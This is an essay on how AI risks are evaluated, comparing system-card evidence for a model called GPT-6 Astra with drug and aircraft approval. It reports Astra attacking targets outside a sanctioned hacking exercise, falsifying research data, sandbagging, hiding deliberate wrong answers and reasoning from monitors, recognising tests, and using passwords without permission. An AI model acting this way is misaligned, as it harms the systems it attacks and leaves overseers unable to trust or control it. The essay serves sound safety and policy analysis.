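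An aircraft maker can't fly a prototype for billions of hours to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Its engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate how often a catastrophic failure would occur. Suppose a plane crashes only if two independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The crash rate is then one in 10 billion hours. Flight tests check whether the plane behaves as the engineers assumed. The calculation depends on those assumptions, and Boeing assumed for the 737 MAX that pilots would react faster than its own test pilot had.

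For an AI model, the public evidence is mostly a *system card*, the developer's report on its pre-release evaluations. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it announced the release. Astra is a good example because it was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking.

| | Drug | Airliner | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Randomised trials in patients | Failure analysis, laboratory and flight tests | Automated tests, supervised hacking attempts, simulated use |
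| Standard | Endpoint and statistical threshold set before the trial | Highest acceptable failure rates | OpenAI's own danger levels, with "indicative" marks for some tests |
| Who runs the tests | The company and doctors at trial sites | Mostly the manufacturer, plus FAA pilots | OpenAI and at least five outside groups |
| Who decides | FDA | FAA | OpenAI's leaders |

### How OpenAI decided on GPT-6 Astra

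Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a goal. To test this, OpenAI's experts gave Astra real software to attack and watched without offering ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some usual protections and had Astra try the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to take greater control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

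Irregular, an outside security lab, got a milder result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest-to-fake challenges, which use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still made the cautious choice and classed Astra as Critical.

OpenAI's leaders then had to judge whether Astra's safeguards were strong enough for a Critical model, and no test score could settle that. The FDA also relies on judgement when it weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, but unlike OpenAI, it doesn't sell the product it is judging.

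The outside testers had little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days, and it could run tests in bulk and read the model's reasoning on only two of them. The UK's AI Security Institute couldn't finish some of its planned tests. In the institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more clearly prohibited it. OpenAI included these results in the card.

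A drug reviewer who saw a serious side effect in 12% of patients could weigh it against the disease and other treatments, but for AI, nobody had decided how many unauthorised attacks in a simulation would be too many.

### No agreed measure of harm

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about clinical endpoints or airworthiness standards. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. Experts agreed on aviation's rate of one in a billion, but many uses of AI have no accident record from which to derive a failure rate. Even hacking and weapons risks lack agreed tests, the Institute for Security and Technology finds in its commentary on OpenAI's plan for a federal law. The plan would leave a government agency to develop those tests later with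 the companies it measures.

Companies set their own thresholds. For one virology test, OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the score that only the top fifth of human experts reach, and Astra scored 56%. This threshold is sensible, though answering questions well is not the same as helping a novice make a weapon. Other thresholds have weaker support. In one new test, a model must predict which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals. OpenAI set the threshold for danger at 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that the choice was difficult. Astra scored no higher than 0.45, so a somewhat different threshold would have led to the same conclusion.

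On another biology test, Astra scored above the danger mark of 80% only because of how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly and refused many of the others. OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer, in case the model could have answered correctly, and this raised the score to 90%.

Rare failures are hard to measure even when people agree on what counts as a failure. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra sometimes falsified data in a simulated research project. When the instructions explained the harm this would do, it falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. If those runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that the true rate under those instructions is below about one in 6,700. Showing this way that a rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by calculating the failure rate of a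 system from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody knows how to divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates.

Even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce many incidents when a model is heavily used. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehaviour, such as using a password without permission, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce more than 600 serious flags every day if they were all run daily.

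### Tests that wear out

Survival remains an equally useful endpoint no matter how many cancer trials have used it, but an AI test stops being useful once every new model scores near the top, because the scores no longer show which model is more dangerous. This is called *saturation*. For this reason, OpenAI has retired the two tests it used for the High level of hacking ability and is considering retiring two of its four tests for the High level in biology.

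Even new tests may soon become too easy. In the Astra card, OpenAI used SRE-Bench for the first time, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol, released to the public about two months before Astra, solved 69% of the problems when allowed four attempts, while Astra solved 99%.

A high score can also come from memory. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in browser software, and Astra got full marks. But in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from its training data instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra also did well on that version and found two unreported flaws. Fresh tests can solve the memory problem, but new ones have to be made regularly.

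Tests can also contain mistakes. In one biology test, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target without being told how many there were. Some trial versions inferred that there was only one from a label in the test's software that included "single_true". OpenAI disclosed the error and dropped the test. A law that named particular tests would have made dropping it harder.

### Models that recognise a test

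Doctors and patients may behave differently if they know who is getting a new drug, so researchers hide this from them in good trials. Unlike a drug, an AI model can itself react to being tested, and may behave better during a test than it would afterwards.

Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 51% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

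In OpenAI's simulation of staff coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That result is reassuring, but the exclusion removes only the cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion.

A model that recognises a test can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK institute found that Astra often considered whether its hacking exercise was a simulation, and sometimes spotted genuine mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the exercise is simulated, the results exaggerate the danger. But other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before exceeding their instructions, so a model's belief that it is in a test does little to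 protect real systems.

A model might also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly to seem less capable. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to hide the attempt, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show whether it tends to sandbag on its own. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag in secret.

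### Reasoning that is harder to read

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. This gives evaluators a partial record of why the model did what it did, which no drug trial can offer, but the record is getting less reliable.

OpenAI tested how well models can control their written reasoning by giving them odd rules to follow, such as using only lowercase letters. In passages of moderate length, Astra followed the rule 61% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16%, and the older GPT-5.5 2%. Astra also relies less on written reasoning. The UK institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve half of the maths problems that take people about 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was under four minutes.

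In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. When OpenAI also told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and some successful attacks had none. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. Watching actions works less well for sandbagging, where the only visible action is a wrong answer.

OpenAI thinks Astra can't yet hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, because monitors always caught it when it tried to solve hard maths problems in secret. The critical review *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* calls OpenAI's confidence unjustified. OpenAI has promised not to accept a decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds other ways to show that its models behave well. Outsiders can check that promise only if the company discloses the limit.

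### A product that changes, and risks that come before release

The FDA approves a specific drug, and a company that significantly changes the formula needs a new review. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests the same approach for major changes to AI models, but it is hard to decide which changes are major. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that acts all day with little supervision may carry different risks from a chatbot that answers questions, even if both run on the same model.

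Companies also change models and safeguards often. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several updates and additions to its GPT-6 cards from the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed corrections two days after publication, including to a passage about safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, covers a single model with two levels of safeguards, so an approval would have to specify the safeguards as well as the model. But if every change needed a new approval, companies would also have to wait to fix a safety problem.

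Some risks arise before release. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that an AI model, unlike aviation software, may gain unforeseen abilities and be dangerous during development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test at the time. Other industries have gates for this stage. The FDA can block a first human trial, and a new aircraft needs an experimental certificate before its test flights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that pathogens and new chemicals are a closer comparison for AI than aircraft are, because a failed test flight usually does only local damage.

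OpenAI now has an internal gate. Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and then went through a period of restricted use. A monitoring system can alert people who can stop the model's work. The gate is similar to the FDA's before a first trial, except that the company runs it.

Publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, creates a different problem because nobody can take them back. In 1937 FDA inspectors could recover the last 234 gallons of poisonous sulfanilamide. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy them without limit, run them privately and train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Theft has much the same effect, since the weights are essentially a single computer file, as *Certified Safe* explains. A decision to publish weights therefore has to be right the first time, and it should depend on how dangerous the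 model is without safeguards. OpenAI already runs some of its biology tests on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

### Who produces the evidence, and who may publish it

Like AI developers, drug companies and aircraft makers produce most of the evidence about their own products, but they have to submit it to a regulator that can ask for more and refuse the product. No US official has that power over a frontier model's system card. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that OpenAI's plan would let a company write its own report and decide what to leave out, and suggests that a regulator receive an uncut copy.

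*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside audits before a disaster forces governments to require them. Anthropic took a step in that direction in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

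OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers assessments by METR, Apollo, and the AI research groups Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. With a delay of a few months, a report could appear after a newer model has replaced the one it describes.

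These arrangements should produce better evidence than three days of testing. Assessors who see the company's work directly are in a stronger position than NASA's safety staff, who relied on engineers to tell them which problems were serious. But a bank examiner works for a regulator that can give the bank orders, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose which assessors to let in, and their own leaders still decide whether to release a model.

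### Where AI evidence is better

Drug researchers can rarely give the same patient both treatments under identical conditions, but OpenAI could give Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 54,218 tasks, each with the same history up to that point. AI researchers can also repeat a test after every change. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 known attacks that hide instructions in web pages, emails and other material a model reads. With 15 attempts at each goal, the attackers succeeded 27% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. *Certified Safe* notes that most such experiments, once built, are much faster than a flight test or clinical trial.

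AI developers can also learn more after release than drug regulators, who depend heavily on doctors and patients to report side effects. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use, whether the model is being used by staff or customers. This monitoring can miss things, but it doesn't rely on people to submit reports.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it in hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This helps only if someone notices a problem and is willing to act.

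### Does approval regulation suit AI?

Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, doubts that a simple copy of the FDA would work for AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue that even defining the product is hard, because many companies may build on and alter the same model. The possible harms are so uncertain that nobody can give them reliable probabilities, and they may spread well beyond the people who use the model. The number of developers to oversee could also become "so large as to defy manageability", a phrase quoted in *Certified Safe*. Carpenter and Ezell still think better tests and experience with lighter rules could make approval workable, and they note that a demanding regulator would give companies a reason to test more.

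*Certified Safe*, by Salvador, argues for going ahead with a safety gate for AI. A regulator would have to authorise a large model before training began. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The model could go on sale only after passing these tests, and only under stated conditions, which would partly define the product being approved.

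Salvador expects few applicants, because training a leading model could cost $1 billion by 2027. But the plan relies on a computing-power threshold, which has the same weakness as the one in the FRONTIER Act. Salvador cites a forecast that abilities costing more than $150 million to produce in 2024 would cost $1 million by 2028. If so, the regulator would have to oversee many small developers or miss some dangerous models. Salvador calls both this problem and the delay that approval would add "deep" challenges.

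*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also supports approval, using the FAA as an example of certifying a finished product and the FDA as an example of setting checkpoints during development. Regulators who follow an AI model's development from the start should get fewer surprises after approving it.

The two sides agree that today's tests aren't good enough. They disagree more about whether a gate should wait for better ones. Defenders of approval can point out that regulation of drugs and aircraft didn't wait. In 1938 Congress required evidence that drugs were safe, but it didn't require proof that they worked until 1962. Some aircraft certification became compulsory in 1926, with support from industry leaders who thought flying needed federal safety rules to succeed commercially. The government tightened the standards considerably after accidents such as the 1956 crash over the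 Grand Canyon, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recounts.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants perfect tests first. But the early drug gate was weak because it let drugs go on sale by default. Regulators also improved their standards in response to disasters, which would be a terrible way to learn about a technology that might cause a catastrophe.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of when to regulate AI as an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early could lock in bad rules and waiting could leave people unprotected. As a first step, the paper favours California's approach, in which companies disclose their evidence and the government checks it. This should improve the evidence, but it gives no official the power to stop a dangerous model in the meantime.

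The Astra results suggest that an approval gate could start by requiring strong safeguards once a model shows a dangerous ability. Regulators could enforce that rule because a model that breaks into a well-defended browser has shown that it can. Failing a hacking test or behaving well in a simulation proves much less, since the model may have recognised the test or held back. Regulators would therefore find it much harder to enforce a rule requiring proof that a model will behave safely, which is closer to what the FDA and the FAA demand.
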